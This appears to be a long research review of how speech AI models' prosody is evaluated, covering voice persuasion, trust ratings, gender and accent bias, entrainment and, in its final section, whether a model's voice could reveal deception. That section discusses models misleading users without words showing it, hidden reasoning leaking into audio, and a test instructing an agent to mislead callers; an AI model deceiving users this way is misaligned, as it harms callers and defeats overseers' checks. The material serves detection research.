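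Some voices made the false information less convincing. A friendly voice reduced trust from 4.91 to 4.42, and an urgent one from 4.78 to 3.85. In another task, an emotional voice reduced it from 4.41 to 3.47. One participant said the friendly voice sounded too casual for the topic. So if a model sounds friendlier when it gives false answers, an evaluator cannot assume that users believe those answers more.

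The experiment also can't show which part of the prosody was responsible, because the researchers changed the timbre along with the pitch and speed. The normal authoritative voice had a harmonics-to-noise ratio of 11.7 dB, compared with 16.9 dB for the neutral voice. Some voices didn't match their descriptions. The urgent voice was meant to be fast, but it had 4.4 sound onsets a second in the normal version and 4.2 in the exaggerated one, both slower than the neutral voice's 4.6. The exaggerated version was also 9.6 dB quieter than the normal one, although the design called for more volume.

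Zhang and colleagues argue that the manipulation often worked without people consciously detecting it. In a preliminary test, 24 listeners could barely distinguish normal from exaggerated versions (55.7% correct, where guessing would give 50%), but they identified the type of voice from six options 72.2% of the time.

Leschanowsky and colleagues tested a much narrower change in two preregistered studies, with 343 and 594 participants. They altered the speed of the words "Accept" and "Decline" in a voice assistant's spoken requests for permission to use personal data. Slowing a word can make it sound emphasised, so a company might stretch one answer in the hope of promoting it. The changes in speed shifted decisions towards acceptance in a way the researchers had not predicted, and the researchers concluded that the effect was hard to control.

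People were also less likely to grant permission when they heard the request than when they read it, which is evidence against assuming that spoken requests are more persuasive. Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that this is because spoken requests are harder to process.

### What makes a synthetic voice sound trustworthy?

In *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann asked 180 people in the UK to rate how trustworthy six human speakers and six commercial synthetic voices sounded. Each group of six had one man and one woman from each of three ethnic categories (White, Black and south Asian). The speakers in both groups said three short sentences, such as "Hi, the shops are still open." The human speakers recorded each sentence once in their natural tone and once while trying to sound trustworthy.

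Listeners rated the synthetic voices as more trustworthy than humans speaking naturally, but less trustworthy than humans trying to sound trustworthy. Ratings also varied with speech rate, mean pitch, jitter, shimmer, the harmonics-to-noise ratio, cepstral peak prominence and the average balance of frequencies. This suggests that prosody can affect trust, but it doesn't establish how to design a trustworthy-sounding voice. With only 12 speakers, a feature can be related to trust because one or two people who had it also sounded trustworthy for another reason.

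Listeners may also have preferred the synthetic voices partly for their cleaner sound, since the human speakers used their own microphones at home, while the synthetic voices came straight from a file. The researchers set all the recordings to the same level, so the study provides no evidence about loudness.

In the study, listeners from all three ethnic groups rated White speakers higher. The synthetic Black and south Asian voices had Nigerian and Indian accents, while the White ones had British accents, so the difference in ratings for those voices could reflect a reaction to ethnicity, accent or both. An evaluator who asks listeners to judge a model's prosody should therefore compare conditions within one voice, because ratings across voices may partly measure prejudice against the speaker.

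All of these ratings measure listeners' impressions, which may not match their behavior. For example, a person who rates a voice as trustworthy on a seven-point scale may still refuse to give it a credit card number.

### Can an audio model replace the listeners?

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so evaluators may want to use an audio model (a language model that accepts sound) to judge which of two recordings sounds warmer or more insistent. There's little reason to use such a model to measure speech rate or pitch, because an aligner or pitch tracker gives a number that the evaluator can check. It is harder to know whether the model's judgments of warmth or insistence can replace those of human listeners.

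A model built to predict listeners' ratings can miss a change in prosody that people find obvious. In Takagi and colleagues' study, all six automatic scorers missed incorrect Japanese pitch accents. Those models score overall quality, so an audio model asked directly about intonation might do better. But accurate quality ratings wouldn't be enough reason to trust its judgments of prosody.

Accuracy can also differ greatly between properties. The software that labelled the speakers in Hallur and colleagues' study identified sex correctly 97.7% of the time in its developers' tests, but age group only 67.6% of the time. An evaluator who has validated a judge on speed still needs to validate it on warmth or expressiveness.

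Automated labels can also make a test circular. In Hallur and colleagues' data, predicted arousal correlated with pitch variation at 0.54, and the predictor may use pitch variation as a cue. If an assistant announces exciting news in a flat voice and the software labels the recording as low arousal, the protocol compares it with calm human speech, and the flat delivery passes. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the reference group based on the situation, for example by asking people how excited a speaker should sound.

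An audio model could take other shortcuts. It might judge warmth from the words, choose whichever recording comes first or is louder, or associate a particular voice with warmth. To check for the first, the evaluator can record kind and curt scripts in both a warm and a flat delivery. If the model scores kind words in a flat voice above curt words in a warm one when human listeners do the opposite, it is relying too heavily on the text. Playing each pair in both orders and at equal loudness tests for the next two. Pairs of identical recordings show how often the model reports a difference that isn't there.

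A model used as a judge also needs to respond to the size of a change. The evaluator can stretch the same recordings by 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%, then compare how often people and the model call each version slower than the original. If people start to notice at 5% and the model only at 20%, a "no difference" verdict from the model is weak evidence that customers would hear none.

Random errors by a model judge make real differences look smaller. If 70% of listeners find condition A warmer, and the judge reverses the human choice at random 30% of the time, it favours A in only 58% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The difference from 50% shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8, so the evaluator needs roughly six times as many comparisons to detect it. More comparisons don't correct systematic errors, such as the judge's preference for a voice that one condition uses more often.

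Even a judge that perfectly matches human impressions can't replace an experiment on decisions. In the permission study, a model could have correctly identified which word was slower and which sounded emphasised without predicting that people would accept more often.

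## Do models speak differently for different people and roles?

To look for stereotypes and unequal treatment in model voices, some researchers have changed the voice the model hears, and others have changed the role or personality they ask it to play. In most of these experiments, the speaker or the words changed along with the condition, which limits what the results can show about delivery.

### Continuing women's and men's voices

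In a speech continuation task, a model receives the first few seconds of a recording and generates what comes next, ideally in the same voice. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used this task to test whether models preserve breathy and creaky voice equally well for women and men. Earlier research had linked creaky voice, especially in women, with listeners' impressions of lower competence and employability. A model that removed creak mainly from women's voices might be reproducing that prejudice.

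The prompts used 299 texts, 149 from a dataset about gender stereotypes and 150 neutral sentence openings. Male and female synthetic voices read them, and voice conversion software produced versions that were breathy, creaky, or creaky only towards the end. SpeechGPT, VAE-GSLM, SpiritLM Base and SpiritLM Expressive continued the prompts. The researchers compared the cepstral peak prominence, H1–H2 and H1–A3 of the prompts and continuations.

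The continuations drifted back towards ordinary voice, more strongly for female prompts. The female prompts had been slightly creakier than the male ones, but their continuations were breathier and less creaky than those of the male prompts. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that the models suppress breathy and creaky voice more in women. The p-values are mostly below 0.001, but the text doesn't give the sizes of the differences, so it's unclear whether a listener would notice them.

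Results from two of the four models can't support this conclusion, because SpeechGPT used one female voice for every continuation and SpiritLM Base used one male voice. A model with a fixed modal voice will seem to have removed the prompt's creak, even though it never copied the prompt's voice.

SpiritLM Expressive did only slightly better. The similarity between its speaker embeddings and those of the prompts averaged 0.08 to 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. It seemed to have a single female-sounding voice, which it lowered for male prompts. Any difference between its "male" and "female" continuations may therefore come from lowering that voice below its usual pitch.

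Only VAE-GSLM reproduced distinct speakers (0.42 to 0.57), and its results were mixed. After creaky prompts, its male continuations had higher cepstral peak prominence than its female ones, the reverse of the claimed bias. SpiritLM Expressive showed the claimed pattern.

VAE-GSLM also produced a continuation for only 53% of prompts, so the researchers compared the models on the 635 prompts where all of them succeeded, 390 from the stereotype dataset and 245 from the neutral set. If both sets had the same number of versions per text, VAE-GSLM succeeded on about 65% of the stereotype prompts and 41% of the neutral ones, so its failures weren't random. The paper doesn't break the failures down by gender or voice quality. If the model failed mostly on creaky female prompts, for example, the comparison would underrepresent those prompts.

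A plausible alternative is that the models shift every unusual voice towards the average of their training data. In natural speech, women tend to have higher H1–H2 than men, so this shift alone could make the female continuations breathier than the male ones. The conversion software may also have changed the female voices more, leaving a larger change for the models to undo. The vowels could differ too, because the models generated their own words. VAE-GSLM's texts differed between male and female prompts in sentiment and in how capable the speaker seemed.

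As a control, the researchers could narrow this down by running each prompt through the model's encoder and decoder without generating anything new. If the creak disappears at that stage, the conversion to and from audio tokens is removing it. For now, the study gives good evidence that these models lose breathy and creaky voice, but only weak evidence that the loss is greater for women.

### Voices for nurses and fishermen

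Some text-to-speech systems take a script and a written description of how to speak it. *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* (Kuan and Lee, 2025) tested four versions of one such system, Parler-TTS, with instructions like "Act like a nurse". The test used 109 occupations, five wordings of the instruction and ten everyday sentences. Each version made ten recordings of every combination, which gave 500 recordings per occupation. Software then labelled each voice as male or female.

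Parler-TTS tends to favour one gender even without an occupation in the instruction, so the researchers added three control groups. One had no instruction, one asked for an ordinary person, and one replaced the instruction with an irrelevant sentence, such as a description of morning dew.

The occupation often changed whether the speaker sounded male or female. Kuan and Lee report the shifts as residuals, which measure, in units of chance variation, how far the number of male or female voices was from the number expected if occupation made no difference. For "nurse", all four versions shifted towards female voices, with residuals from 7.5 to 24.5. For "fisherman", the residuals for male voices reached 26.6, although one version differed from only one of the three control groups.

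Making four times as many recordings would double every residual even if the voices stayed the same, so a residual can't be read as a change in percentage points. With 1,308 comparisons (109 occupations, four versions and three controls), about 65 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. We can have little confidence in the weakest published residuals, around 1.5, but chance can't explain the results for nurses.

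The study found no significant effect on speaking rate, measured in phonemes, words and syllables per second. Every occupation had the same scripts, so differences in wording couldn't have hidden an effect, but a small one is still possible.

Kuan and Lee didn't measure pitch, but average pitch must have changed if the share of female voices did. Suppose the male voices average 120 Hz and the female voices 200 Hz. If "nurse" raises the share of female voices from 50% to 95%, the average rises from 160 to 196 Hz, or 3.5 semitones, without any speaker talking in a higher voice. The experiment shows which speakers Parler-TTS picks for an occupation. An evaluator would need to keep the speaker fixed to measure how the word "nurse" changes the way that speaker talks.

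Instructions meant to correct the stereotype often failed. Adding "recognizing that this occupation can be male or female" switched many male-dominated jobs to mostly female voices in all four versions. The system may have reacted to the word "female" and ignored the rest of the sentence.

### Thirty voices from ten adjectives

ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, lets customers create a voice by describing it. In *The Sound of Silencing*, Ross, Markl and colleagues (2026) prompted the company's system with "a voice that sounds" followed by one of ten adjectives, three times per adjective. Five adjectives described status (competent, confident, educated, intelligent and professional) and five described warmth or likeability (considerate, friendly, kind, polite and warm). Each voice read a neutral scientific fact. Sixty North American listeners each heard ten clips of about one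 second and described each speaker's gender, race, age and accent.

Most listeners heard 26 of the 30 voices as male. The exceptions were all three "kind" voices and one "friendly" voice. Listeners also heard nearly all the voices as white and most as American or British. They heard British accents in all the "polite" and "educated" voices.

Ross and colleagues conclude that the system disproportionately produces white men's voices when a customer asks for a competent voice. But it produced mostly men's voices for the other adjectives too, and the study had no neutral request, such as "a voice". The simplest explanation is that the system usually produces men's voices whatever the adjective. The scientific texts may also have made men's voices more likely.

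All 15 voices for the status adjectives were heard as men, compared with 11 of 15 for the likeability adjectives. The researchers reported this difference as significant, with "p>0.001", presumably a misprint for "p<0.001". But counting each voice as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.10.

The evidence about "kind" is stronger. If four women's voices had been distributed at random among the 30, some adjective would have received three of them only about 1% of the time. This supports a claim about the prompt "a voice that sounds kind", but not necessarily about kindness in general, because listeners heard all the "considerate" and "warm" voices as men.

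In the poster *Kind is the Opposite of Competent*, the same team (Ross, Hall-Lew and colleagues) measured the voices' pitch (F0) and articulation rate. The "kind" voices and the woman's "friendly" voice were very high-pitched, while the other 26 averaged close to a typical man's pitch. The "competent" voices were especially low-pitched. Two of the "kind" voices were also among the slowest, and the lowest-pitched "competent" voice was the second fastest.

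The high pitch can't be separated from the speaker's gender because none of the "kind" speakers were men. A better test would use the prompts "a man who sounds kind" and "a man who sounds competent", and the same for women, then compare the voices within each gender.

Accent causes a similar problem. In the recordings with a "t" between vowels, the "competent" and "confident" voices pronounced it crisply, while the "kind" and "warm" voices used the softer American sound, closer to a "d". The crisp "t" may convey competence, or those voices may have British accents. The speed comparisons are also weak because the three voices for each adjective each read a different sentence.

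### Can a fixed voice show a stereotype?

Liu and colleagues found that stereotyped topics didn't make speech-to-speech models sound more masculine or feminine. They give this result little weight because these models usually answer in a preset voice, so they can't switch to a woman's voice when the subject is nursing, for example. They argue that passing the test therefore doesn't show that a model is fair.

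That goes slightly too far, because one speaker can still talk in a higher or softer voice. But their femininity index would be poor at detecting this, because it averages four standardised scores: F0, vocal tract resonances, and the outputs of two gender classifiers. If pitch alone rose by one standard deviation, the index would rise by only 0.25. Reporting F0 separately for each topic would test delivery better.

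The models did show stereotypes in what they said. When Liu and colleagues asked them to identify a speaker's gender, the models mostly inferred it from the topic. They misidentified 90% of speakers whose topic is stereotypically associated with the other gender, such as a man discussing nurseries, but only 2% of speakers whose topic matched their gender. A fair-sounding voice is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't rely on stereotypes elsewhere.

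### Carrying a style forward

People in conversation tend to adjust their pitch, loudness and speed towards each other, which researchers call entrainment. A model might do this too, and some developers build it in deliberately. The system in *PRISM* (2026) speaks more gently to users who sound uncertain, and adds short pauses to its replies to users who pause often. Such a rule could affect groups unequally even if it doesn't mention them. For example, if non-native speakers pause more while searching for words, they'll hear more pauses in the replies.

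A test of ProsodyLM (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is sometimes relevant to this question but easy to misread. ProsodyLM represents speech as text plus five numbers for each word: its duration, its energy, and the median, range and slope of its pitch. The researchers trained it on about 30,000 hours of audiobooks. In the test, the model received two lines of dialogue, one from Tom and one from Mary, in contrasting styles. It then voiced a second line for each character.

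With ProsodyLM, the contrasts in pitch and speed carried over to the second lines. Their average F0 differed by 47.9 (presumably hertz) when the first lines had contrasted in pitch, and their speed differed by 1.09 text symbols a second when the first lines had contrasted in speed. For two comparison models, which had the same training but used other kinds of speech tokens, the pitch differences were only 0.7 and 1.6. ProsodyLM's energy difference was 0.038, with a reported spread of 0.047, so there's no clear evidence that loudness carried over.

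This shows that ProsodyLM can reproduce how each character spoke earlier. It isn't entrainment, in which Mary would start to sound more like Tom, because the model kept the two characters' speech distinct. To test for entrainment, Qian and colleagues could keep Mary's first line the same, raise or lower Tom's pitch, and measure whether the pitch of Mary's second line shifts in the same direction.

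In another of their tests, which is closer to a real exchange, one character mishears a sentence and the speaker repeats it with a correction. People normally slow down when they do this. ProsodyLM slowed by 5%, about the smallest change in tempo that listeners can detect, while the established systems GPT-4o, ElevenLabs and Step-Audio all sped up. The repetition also included the words "No, I said", so part of the difference may come from the text.

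### What happens after an interruption

In *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) measured how the speech of five commercial and open models changed during a conversation. They played recorded questions to the models, then interrupted the answers with a new request, 200 times per model. For the trials in which a model responded to the interruption, they compared its speech just before the interruption with its speech afterwards. The paper doesn't give units for pitch and level, but hertz and decibels would fit. Asterisks mark changes with p < 0.05.

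| System | Share of interruptions answered | Change in words a minute | Change in mean pitch | Change in mean level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | +19.0* | +5.6* | −0.1 |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | +1.0 | −1.0 | −1.5* |
| Moshi | 50% | +59.6* | −8.9* | −4.0* |
| Gemini | 33% | +18.1* | +3.3 | −0.4 |
| Nova Sonic | 24% | −11.6 | +1.0 | −1.9* |

The researchers interpret GPT-4o's faster, higher speech as an emphatic way of taking back the turn. A simpler explanation is that the first segment comes from the middle of one reply and the second from the start of another. Pitch tends to fall over a sentence, and openings such as "Sure, let's do that" are quick to say, so a model could speak faster and higher without reacting to the interruption.

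The experiment lacks a control in which the user asks an ordinary second question after the model has finished speaking. If GPT-4o starts that reply just as fast and high-pitched, the interruption didn't cause the change. The p-values are also hard to compare across systems, because some systems answered far fewer interruptions. Gemini sped up about as much as GPT-4o, but its p-value was 0.037 rather than below 0.001, probably in part because it answered fewer than half as many interruptions.

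### Shuffled conversations as a baseline

Two speakers can sound alike without adapting to each other, for example because they have similar voices or because both are talking loudly in a noisy room. Researchers who study entrainment therefore compare real conversations with shuffled ones.

In *A Discriminative Acoustic-Prosodic Approach for Measuring Local Entrainment*, Willi, Borrie and colleagues (2018) recorded 53 pairs of people looking for differences between two pictures. They divided each person's turns into three blocks, then made two "sham" conversations per pair, 106 in total, by matching one partner's blocks with the wrong blocks from the other. The sham conversations keep the same two voices, but a turn no longer follows the one it was responding to.

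An evaluator could use the same idea for a voice assistant:

adaptation = average |user − reply| in shuffled pairs − average |user − reply| in real pairs

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. If the average pitch difference between a user's turn and a reply is 3.4 semitones in shuffled pairs and 3.0 in real ones, replies are 0.4 semitones closer to the turns they answer than to other turns. Each conversation should count as one observation, since its turns share a user and a topic.

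Willi and colleagues also searched 418 acoustic features for the combinations that best separated real from sham conversations. They used these combinations to predict which pairs had found more differences between the pictures. The best of three classifiers was right for 72% of 50 conversations, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common outcome. An evaluator who copies this search should test the chosen features on new conversations.

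Shuffling also can't rule out a cause that affects both speakers. Suppose a user sounds sad when asking about a funeral, and the assistant speaks slowly because its reply contains the word "funeral". The real pair will match better than a shuffled one. Even a cascade whose synthesiser never receives the user's audio could therefore appear to adapt to the user's voice.

The same difficulty affects *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent* (Mehlman, Zareno and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 30 groups of adults and ten families talking to an animated alien. A hidden operator chose the alien's lines from a script, so the alien couldn't adapt to anyone. The researchers compared people within the same turn (one question from the alien and the answers to it) with people across different turns of the same session.

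Adults' average pitches were 25.8 Hz closer within a turn than across turns, but neither adults' nor children's pitches moved closer to the alien's in this comparison. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that people may feel less need to build rapport with something that isn't human. The recording method could also explain the difference, because the researchers cut each person's speech out of one shared recording, where overlapping talk and background noise could make two people's measurements more similar within a turn. The alien's speech came from a separate clean file, which would have avoided this.

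An evaluator can replay the same user speech to a model with only one property changed, which is difficult to do in a conversation between two people. For example, software can raise the pitch of a question by three semitones without changing the words. If the pitch of the model's replies also rises, the change in the question's sound caused it. The shuffled baseline is more useful for recordings of real users, because those conversations can't be rerun.

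### Do replies sound different to different users?

Most recent tests of how models treat different users score the words of the replies. In *VIBE* (2026), the model DeSTA disproportionately recommended cooking and yoga to women, and hiking and martial arts to men. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), models gave the least helpful replies to women with Eastern European accents. Those replies had an average helpfulness score of 3.15, compared with 3.62 for replies to women with southern British accents. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, one model's replies to women with Eastern European accents were on average 18 words shorter than its replies to men with the same accent.

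These results show that the models' replies depend on the user's voice, but none of them measures pitch, pace or voice quality.

Benchmarks for empathetic speech generally use ratings to assess how a reply sounds. *EchoMind* (2025) plays models the same script in different vocal styles and has another model judge the replies. For GPT-4o-Audio, the judge's agreement with people was 0.34 to 0.38 on vocal empathy, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 on the scores for text. The vocal scores are therefore a weak substitute for listeners or acoustic measurements.

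*ParaS2S* (2025) gives a reply full marks if both its content and tone suit the user's emotion, age or gender. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) points out that this score doesn't directly measure whether the reply depended on the user's voice. A model that sounds warm to everyone could score well with sad users without detecting their sadness.

The benchmarks also differ on what a good model should do. *ParaS2S* includes an example of a perfect reply that suggests different swimwear to men and women, while *VIBE* counts it as bias when a model suggests handbags to women and electronics to men. Tone raises the same problem, since a slower voice might help an older user with poor hearing but insult one who hears well.

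The bank's voice agent spoke 8% more slowly to callers with one accent. To test directly whether the accent caused this, an evaluator would record many speakers of each accent asking the same question. With only one speaker per accent, the agent could be reacting to that person's pitch or pace. The agent would reply both with a fixed sentence and in its own words. The evaluator would then use software to give all the recordings the same speaking rate and repeat the test. If the agent still spoke more slowly to callers with that accent, it wouldn't just be matching their pace.

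## Can a model's voice reveal deception?

Research on people has found a few vocal cues to lying, but they are weak and vary between speakers. Deception here means trying to make someone believe something false. A false statement can also be a mistake or a line from a play, so a useful test has to distinguish deception from both.

### An interview study with 340 people

*Acoustic-Prosodic Indicators of Deception and Trust in Interview Dialogues* (Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg, 2018) analyses a lying game played in English by 340 native speakers of American English or Mandarin. Each person answered 24 questions about their own life and made up false answers to a random half. A stranger behind a curtain then interviewed them and judged which answers were true. The speaker earned a dollar for each lie the interviewer believed and lost a dollar for each one caught, according to *Cross-Cultural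 Production and Detection of Deception from Speech* (Levitan, An and colleagues, 2015).

The 2018 study compared eight features of true and false answers: the mean and maximum of pitch and of intensity, speaking rate, jitter, shimmer and the noise-to-harmonics ratio. Only maximum pitch and maximum intensity differed significantly, and both were higher in lies. The differences were small. The t-value for maximum pitch was 4.37 over about 7,100 answers, which implies a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations (2 × 4.37/√7,113). With a difference of that size, a random lie would have a higher maximum pitch than a random true answer about 53% of the time. The tests also treated each answer, rather than each person, as a data point, so the p-values may be too small.

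It's odd that both maxima rose while both means stayed the same. A longer answer gives the pitch more chances to reach an extreme, so if people talked longer when lying, the maxima could rise without any change in delivery. The eight features don't include answer length, so the published tests can't rule this out.

The cues also differed between groups. Maximum pitch rose significantly in men and native Mandarin speakers when they lied, but not in women or native English speakers. Native Mandarin speakers also seemed to slow down when lying, though Levitan and colleagues estimated speaking rate from the ratio of voiced to unvoiced frames, which can also change with pauses and voice quality. The 2015 paper describes earlier work in which some people raised their pitch when lying and others lowered it.

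The researchers then trained a classifier on 384 acoustic features. The best version, which also used gender and native language, had an accuracy of 75.21%, well above the 56.75% for the human interviewers and 50% for guessing. Levitan and colleagues instead compare those baselines with the classifier's F1 of 72.77 (F1 combines precision and recall into one score). That comparison is less fair because the baselines appear to be accuracies, and a program that labelled every answer a lie would have an F1 of 66.7 on this balanced dataset.

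It's less clear how well the classifier would work on speakers it wasn't trained on. The researchers put 80% of the answers in the training set and 20% in the test set, and they don't mention keeping each speaker's answers in the same set. Everyone lied about half the time, so recognising a speaker wouldn't be enough to spot a lie. But the classifier could still have learned that one speaker gets louder when lying and another gets quieter, which wouldn't help with a new speaker.

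### Other evidence on human liars

*Paraverbal indicators of deception* (Sporer and Schwandt, 2006) combined the results of many studies. Of nine speech behaviours, two were reliably related to lying when Sporer and Schwandt weighted the studies by size, and four when they didn't. Liars tended to have a higher pitch, take longer to start answering, make more speech errors and give shorter answers. Most of these effects varied considerably from study to study. If lies in the Columbia study were also shorter, answer length would be a less likely explanation for its maxima, although its interviewers could prolong an answer by asking follow-up questions.

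A larger 2003 review by Bella DePaulo and colleagues found an average rise in pitch of about 0.21 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen lie would have a higher pitch than a randomly chosen truth about 56% of the time. However, Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) argue in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States* that researchers have drawn overly broad conclusions from one much-cited meta-analysis, which they say doesn't show that nonverbal behaviour is useless as an indicator.

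Commercial voice stress analysers have done worse than the Columbia classifier. Their makers claim these programs detect lies by measuring tiny tremors that stress causes in the voice. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) describes a field test of two popular ones, CVSA and LVA, in an Oklahoma jail. Researchers asked 319 recently arrested men about drug use, then checked their answers with urine tests. On average, the programs caught 15% of the lies (21% for LVA and 8% for CVSA) and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the truthful answers. The institute puts the programs' overall accuracy at about 50%.

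About 14% of the men lied. If the same rates applied to each man, with alarms for 15% of liars and 8.5% of truthful men, then 2.1% of the men would be liars with an alarm (0.14 × 0.15) and 7.3% would be truthful men with one (0.86 × 0.085), so only 22% of the alarms would be correct. The analysers may still have discouraged lying, since 40% of arrestees lied in an earlier survey at the same jail without them.

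Makers of such devices often object that laboratory subjects have too little at stake, so the jail test matters. According to a summary of a field study by Palmatier, no study in a series of laboratory studies had found that CVSA could detect stress or deception better than chance. A polygraph organisation hosts that summary, and polygraph examiners compete with voice stress analysis, but the jail results support the same conclusion.

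### Why lying might change a voice

There are three common explanations for vocal cues in people:

- Arousal. Fear of being caught may tighten the muscles of the larynx and raise the pitch.
- Mental effort. Inventing a story and keeping it consistent may cause delays, pauses and errors. Levitan and colleagues think this is why only the non-native speakers slowed down, since they were already working harder to speak English.
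- Attempted control. Liars who worry about their voice may try to keep it steady and end up sounding flat.

Arousal and control push pitch variation in opposite directions, which may partly explain why people differ so much.

None of these can be assumed in a model, which has no larynx and normally does about the same amount of computation for each audio token whether the sentence is true or false. Delay is a possible exception, because a model that reasons silently before answering may start its reply later if it reasons for longer before a lie. But the delay also depends on how hard the question is and how busy the servers are, and some designs hide it. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes one that speaks a separate "think-aloud" response to fill the silence while the main model reasons.

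### What can reach the voice?

In a cascade, the synthesiser receives only the text of the reply and any style instruction. In the notation used earlier for prosody and text:

MI(hidden state; audio | text, instruction) = 0

When a language model passes only text and a speaking instruction to a speech generator, the hidden state is whatever the language model has computed but not written down. An evaluator who already knows the text and the instruction learns nothing more about that state from the audio. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) describes a system with a similar connection. Its language model writes the reply and can add a speaking instruction based on the user and the conversation, and a speech generator with a fixed voice then reads the reply.

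Such a language model could specify a reassuring tone just before a false promise. That instruction would be evidence of deception, but reading it directly is easier than inferring it from pitch. Timing might reveal a little more. The generator can start speaking before the language model has finished writing, so a delay in writing could produce an audible pause.

In some speech-to-speech models, the part that produces the voice receives more than text. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with a "Thinker" that writes text and a "Talker" that turns it into speech. The Talker also receives the Thinker's internal representations, which are lists of numbers the Thinker calculates as it processes each token. *SHANKS* (2025) retrained this model to reason silently. The retrained model's Talker doesn't receive the silent reasoning, but it does receive the representations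 of the words in the reply. The Thinker calculates these after the reasoning, so they could contain information about it. A plan to mislead the user could therefore affect the voice without appearing in the words.

In the next version, the Talker no longer receives the Thinker's representations of text, partly because the developers believe they contain the same information as the text (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025). It still receives audio and visual features and the conversation history. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) explains that such inputs let the Talker adjust its prosody, loudness and emotion to the conversation. In these versions, a change in voice before a false statement may show only that the Talker is responding to the same conversation as the Thinker.

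Text models seem to have internal information that could leave a trace in their output. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, can detect deception that the model doesn't put into words. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), researchers strengthened features associated with uncertainty inside a small text model, and one of its answers changed from "someone can start a fire" to "someone could start a fire".

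In that example the uncertainty appeared in the words, so a transcript would show it. If a speech generator received the same internal information, its training would determine whether its pitch rose, fell or stayed the same, and the pitch of two models could change in opposite directions.

### Imitating a liar

A model may also have learned how liars sound in fiction. Audiobook narrators and actors often give a dishonest character a nervous or oily voice. If an evaluator tells a model to play a con artist, the model may do the same, and a detector trained on those recordings would learn to recognise the performance. The detector might then miss a model that was trying to mislead a customer, because that model would do better to sound ordinary.

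Vocal signs of doubt raise the same problem. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) lists the usual ones in human speech, including longer delays, more pauses, slower speech, rising endings and more variable pitch. A model might reproduce these when its reply contains the words "I'm not sure". But it may well read a wrong answer in a confident voice if the answer is worded confidently.

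Judging by research preprints, no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a model's prosody when it speaks truly and falsely, or when it is confidently right and confidently wrong. *Lies We Can See* (2026), the nearest work, studies deception by AI agents through their words and their behaviour in a virtual world, not through the sound of a voice.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) has limited relevance to deception, because its "hallucinations" are places where a text-to-speech model misreads its script. The model's uncertainty about its next audio token correlated moderately with these errors (0.64 to 0.65) but showed no consistent pattern for prosody errors. Even a consistent pattern for prosody would only reflect uncertainty about how to read a sentence, so it wouldn't help detect whether the sentence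 is true.

### A test that would count

The test must compare the same words in a context that makes them true and a context that makes them false. Suppose a travel company's voice agent has one of two timetables. In the first, the last train leaves at ten and the last bus at nine. In the second, the times are swapped. A caller asks about the last train, and the agent says, "The last train leaves at ten." The sentence is true with the first timetable and false with the second. Both times appear in both timetables, so the false sentence doesn't introduce a word missing from the context.

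The evaluator also records "The last train leaves at nine", which is true when the "ten" sentence is false, and vice versa. Averaging over the two sentences removes any effect of the word "ten" or of a particular timetable.

That still leaves a difference in predictability. *Back to the Future* (2025) confirms that people shorten words that are predictable from the surrounding words. A model trained on human speech may do this too, so it could say "ten" more slowly when the timetable lists nine, even if it is openly reading out a wrong answer. Qian and colleagues found that ProsodyLM changes how it delivers a repeated sentence depending on what the other character misheard, so the model might also stress "ten" for contrast.

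To separate deception from mere falsehood, the evaluator can borrow a design from *Telling FIBS*. One of its datasets comes from Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest. The researchers crossed the player's side with the truth of the statement, giving 1,673 statements in each of four groups. The honest players' false statements came from replaying their turns with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood. For the travel agent, the two instructions could be "Inform the caller" and "Mislead the caller". Here are made-up speech rates in syllables a second, averaged over both sentences:

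| Instruction | Sentence matches the timetable | Sentence contradicts the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Inform the caller | 4.50 | 4.41 |
| Mislead the caller | 4.46 | 4.35 |

An evaluator who compared only an honest truth with a deceptive falsehood would find a slowdown of 0.15 syllables a second, or 3.3%. But contradicting the timetable slows the agent by 0.09 even when it has no instruction to mislead, and the instruction slows it by 0.04 even when the sentence is true. The part specific to deceptive falsehoods is:

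(4.35 − 4.46) − (4.41 − 4.50) = −0.02

All four averages are worth reporting because the subtraction can also remove a real signal. If an honest agent's internal state is similar when someone makes it say something false, the cue would appear in both rows of the right-hand column and cancel out.

With an open model, the evaluator can insert the sentence as the reply and let the model speak it. A commercial model may need an instruction to say the exact words, which makes the task more like reading aloud than lying. A second test can let the model choose its answer. The caller asks, "Is the last train at ten?", and the agent is allowed to answer only "Yes, it is" or "No, it isn't", so every lie has the same words as some true answer. These clips are too short to measure speech rate reliably, so this test is better suited to measuring pitch and voice quality.

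Multiple-choice questions allow a similar test for confident errors. The model says "The answer is B" in response to many questions, and the evaluator compares how the sentence sounds when it is right and when it is wrong. Hard questions produce more errors and perhaps more hesitant speech, so the evaluator needs to pair each wrong answer with a right one to which the model gave a similar probability.

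A classifier then has to pick out the deceptive falsehoods. With 60 facts, two sentences per fact, four conditions and three renditions, there are 1,440 recordings per voice. The evaluator could train the classifier on the recordings of 40 facts and test it on those of the other 20, so that no fact appears in both sets. The classifier should also have to work on a voice missing from the training data and on a different model. A cue that works only for one voice of one model may still be useful for that voice.

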